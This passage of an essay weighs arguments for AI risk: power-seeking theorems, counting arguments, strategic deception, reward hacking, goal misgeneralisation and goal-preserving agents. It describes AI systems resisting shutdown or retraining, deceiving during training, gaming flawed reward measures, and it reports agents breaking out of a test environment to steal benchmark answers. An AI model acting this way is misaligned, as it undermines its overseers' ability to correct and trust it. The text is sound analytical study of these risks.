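The dial doesn't represent outcomes or search through them, so the theorem requires neither an explicit objective nor search. When Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to machine learning, they treat the training process as what can be redirected. Designers supply a reward function and training returns a policy, which could be a lookup table. One of their examples is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first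 room, so no choice of reward will make it produce a policy that leaves. An algorithm that explores better can produce policies that leave, and most reward functions will then favour leaving because far more outcomes lie outside the room than in it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and so more likely to produce systems that seek power.

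It does matter that the choice depends on outcomes. Suppose the character has five possible first actions and will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. A rule that scores the actions at random and takes the highest will choose one of the other four 80% of the time, and the character will die. A rule that scores where the character eventually ends up will usually choose the ladder, because that is the only way to reach most of the game. The twitching robot resembles the first rule, since its list of movements doesn't depend on where they lead.

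### Trained systems are not random draws

Gallow accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI system's desires are random, and still found less than Omohundro had predicted. Random desires make a rational agent somewhat more likely to keep its present desires and to choose acts that leave less to chance or give it more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

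In the example of the fork, random desires usually favour going right first, because three of the four plans begin that way. This is consistent with Gallow's result that random desires are as likely to favour any one plan over another as the reverse. The plan of going left to A beats the plan of going right to B exactly half the time. A bias towards having more choices can also work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so random desires usually favour pulling the trigger.

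Gallow set aside the more basic objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that reshuffling an agent's utilities reveals little about what the agent will do, or even about what it might easily have done. A man who helps an old woman across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. If his values were randomly reassigned among these four outcomes, he would prefer a crime three times out of four. But nothing in his upbringing assigned his values at random, so it doesn't follow that he had only a one-in-four chance of being decent.

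Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how one lists the outcomes. Suppose that going left leads to Dreamland instead of a single "off" state. Dreamland is a set of states that the system can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are three end states on the right, the best of the thirteen is in Dreamland with probability 10/13, or about 77%. By the same reasoning as before, most systems would go left. Anyone who objects that a sensible system would not care which sheep it counted gives up the assumption that the utilities are independent, and must then explain which outcomes in the original problem are really different.

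These objections seem decisive against treating 3/4 as an estimate of how often real systems will resist shutdown, but they are weaker in situations that training did not cover. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) counted only the goals that fit a system's training and argued, in Clark's summary, that a system that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The idea is that training leaves open how much the system values states it never reached. The argument assumes that the system has learned a goal rather than just habits.

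Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim about power. It is often impossible to rank options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a shipyard and a laboratory each make some things possible that the other does not. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because a position from which it can bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other, whatever it wants. Thorstad would reply that most people want money but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. A catastrophe requires a system that wants power enough to disempower humanity for it, and none of the theorems concerns how strongly a system wants power compared with everything else it values.

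Researchers have begun to test whether training pushes language models in this direction. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines versions of the open model OLMo-3 from different stages of training. That training includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. A second model checks OLMo-3's answers for reasoning about self-preservation, resources and the like. This kind of test detects such reasoning in a model's answers, but it doesn't show whether the model would act on it or what inside the model produces it.

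### Deception with a plan behind it

A strategically deceptive system behaves well during training because it expects this to help it get something else later. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that doubts the usual stories about such systems, identifies two assumptions behind those stories. The first is that training gives a system preferences about outcomes that apply in every context and extend beyond the current training episode. The second is that the system represents these preferences internally and plans to bring about the outcomes they rank highest. The network that goes to the end of each maze during training so that it can pursue green arrows later fits both assumptions. It also needs a world model that includes its own training.

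The usual case for expecting such systems has two steps. First, a limit on a goal, such as "only until this episode ends", may make the goal more complicated to represent, so a training process that favours simplicity might drop the limit. Second, very many long-term goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training, but only a few goals amount to wanting what people want. The second step is another counting argument, so Thorstad's objection also applies to it. The number of deceptive goals matters only if training is about as likely to produce any one of them as any honest one.

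The other story in the essay begins with human raters, who predictably reward some dishonest answers. Training then favours a model that works out what the raters will reward and does it. If the model comes to value reward for its own sake, it has a reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward. But biased raters can also produce falsehoods in a much simpler way. A model may learn to praise bad poems because praise scored well, without any aim that the praise serves. It still misleads its users, but it has no reason to hide what it did when someone investigates.

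### Extreme pursuit of a flawed measure

Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run its trials. Real cases are milder, such as an agent that was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in sight, learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

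The agent with the bucket did not need to represent its reward or think of the trick in advance. It tried many behaviours during training, which reinforced those that scored well, so the search that found the flaw may have taken place entirely in training. Russell's system, by contrast, had never been rewarded for giving people tumours, so it had to think of the plan, predict the effects and score them by the flawed objective.

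The risk from a flawed explicit objective also grows with the number of plans a system considers. Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits the flaw, and such plans score higher than any other plan. A system that picks the best of ten random plans has about a 1% chance of choosing an exploit, while one that picks the best of ten thousand is almost certain to choose one.

Thorstad answers that current language models understand instructions far better than this. When Thorstad suggested to GPT-4o that it might infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the crudest version of the worry, since designers don't need to write a complete formula for what they want if the system can interpret instructions. But an answer in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do after long training on a flawed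 measure. A system can also understand what people meant without acting on that understanding. For example, the chess network described earlier often rated the correct move as better for its player and then played a different one.

### Running past the coin

A system can also competently pursue the wrong thing even when the training measure was correct. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over pits and avoiding monsters. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was not the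 one its designers intended. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

A tendency to run right while avoiding obstacles is enough to explain this. The agent need not represent the end of the level, compare routes or predict the results of its jumps. Later cases are similar. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, so it learned to cut them down as fast as possible. In a new environment, it destroyed the forest. The damage depended on how well the agent could cut down trees, regardless of what it represented.

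Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as systems meet a wider range of situations in training. Another of Langosco's agents learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. That is probably true, but GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a useless key in the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, though this did no harm. Thorstad is right that no example so far comes close to showing a system that would disempower humanity because of a misgeneralised goal.

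A habit is also easier to stop than a plan. A wall too high to jump would defeat the CoinRun agent, whereas an agent that represented the end of the level and could search for routes might find a way round. But developers train systems on so many kinds of obstacle that a large collection of habits can be hard to stop. People may also have to respond to a system's behaviour before anyone knows what produced it. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. They did this to steal the answers to a benchmark, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, but the evaluation group METR found in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

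The table lists the minimum that each danger seems to require. "Usually" means that a system might pose the danger without the property, but only in a narrower range of situations.

| Danger | Preferences about outcomes | Long horizon | World model | Search | Represented objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown or gathering resources in ways that training never rewarded | yes | past the shutdown | yes, including the off switch | usually | usually |
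| Strategic deception | yes | past the end of training | yes, including the training | usually | yes |
| Finding new ways to exploit a flawed measure | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | no | no | no | no | no |
| Resisting, misleading or exploiting out of habits that training rewarded | no | no | no | no | no |

### Planning without seeking power

Some systems have several of these properties and are still harmless, and Shah gave Google Maps as an example. Kosoy objected that a generally intelligent system would be different. Shah suggested that an AI system could be very good at finding plans that give people what they want when people carry out the plans themselves, without the system pursuing resources. Kosoy thought it made little difference who carries out the plan, because people who blindly follow a plan they cannot understand become an extension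 of the AI, and people who can understand it might as well check it and then let the AI carry it out.

Kosoy is right that a plan can be dangerous even if the planner wants nothing. If someone asks a planner with a broad world model for the surest way to raise a company's profits, its answer may include bribing an official, simply because that plan scored well. Google Maps is safe largely because it compares only routes. But checking plans is more useful than Kosoy's reply suggests, because a planner that has no preference about whether anyone follows its plans has no reason to disguise what is in them.

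Eric Drexler made the most detailed case for relying on limited systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each of which performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, and then stops. Some services would help to develop others, so even AI research could be automated without any single system having plans for the world. The main difficulty is that people also want help with jobs such as running a company or winning a lawsuit, which are hard to divide into pieces that nobody has to coordinate. A collection of services may also steer towards an outcome that none of them represents, just as Flint's optimising systems can have a target that does not belong to any one part. Tarsney expects developers to choose increasingly agentic systems because such systems can replace human labour, although intelligence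 itself may not require agency.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questioned whether the systems that businesses want would be goal-directed in the dangerous sense. Systems that get things done are profitable, but they may be far less goal-directed than a utility maximiser that would sacrifice everything else to its goal. A sales manager can work hard to meet a target without trying to control the market for ever. Grace had argued the year before that coherence arguments might give such systems a reason to become more consistent, but becoming more consistent need not turn them into utility maximisers of that kind.

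"Two Tales of AI Takeover" describes a simple case of this weaker kind. A rat has learned to walk three steps and press a lever when it hears a note. If the experimenters move it further from the lever, it walks six steps, and it may find a way round an obstacle. The rat's behaviour is directed at an outcome but doesn't require long-term plans. The essay predicts that developers will train AI systems that are goal-directed in this sense, but argues that the takeover stories require more than this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that these stories assume a single overriding goal, whereas a language model picks its answers at random from plausible continuations of a conversation. Randomness alone offers little protection, though, because a model can choose different words each time and still complete the same task.

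Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed building powerful systems with no goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that produces theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would include estimates of uncertainty. The system would explain and predict but not act. It could supervise an ordinary AI agent by estimating the probability of harm from each action the agent proposed. A fixed rule would block the action if the estimate was too high.

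Critics doubt that such a system would stay passive. Anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to bring about some outcome and then taking that action. Its predictions can also affect events, since a forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on the bank. If training rewarded accurate forecasts in such cases, it could favour self-fulfilling ones, and the system would be influencing the world without anyone having given it a goal. Another objection is that companies that sell agents may have little reason to switch to a system that only answers questions, though they might still use one to supervise their agents.

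### Finding and changing an objective

An explicit objective may also make a system easier to correct, just as it made the searcher easier to redirect than the table of routes. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed that if researchers could find the part of a network that specifies what its search should look for, they could write in a different target instead of relying on training to produce the right one.

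An experiment on a network from Langosco's study comes closer to this than most. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner, and it often went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels in the network that track the cheese's location. By changing the activations in those channels, they could often steer the network's mouse towards another square, but their control was only partial. They may have changed where the network represented the cheese as being rather than changing its goal, and the same difficulty arises in telling an edit to the searcher's map from an edit to its objective.

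If the CoinRun agent moves right because of many small reactions to walls, gaps and monsters, it has no single target that developers could rewrite. They would have to train it on levels with the coin in other places and hope these covered the cases that mattered. But a system that developers can easily correct is also easy to corrupt, as Flint's ball-carrying robot shows.

A system that plans may also have a reason to prevent the correction. Suppose an agent will choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, and a change in its desires would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever it now prefers. There are three possible results: *a* or *b* with its present desires, or *a* with the new ones. If the utilities it now assigns to these results are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that the best result is one in which it keeps its desires.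 This bias towards preserving desires is the only item on the usual list of instrumental goals that Gallow's analysis supports. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

If some systems do protect their goals, they could more easily interfere with retraining than with direct edits to their weights, because retraining depends on how a system behaves while developers are watching. An engineer can edit the stored weights while the system is not running, but has to find the objective first.
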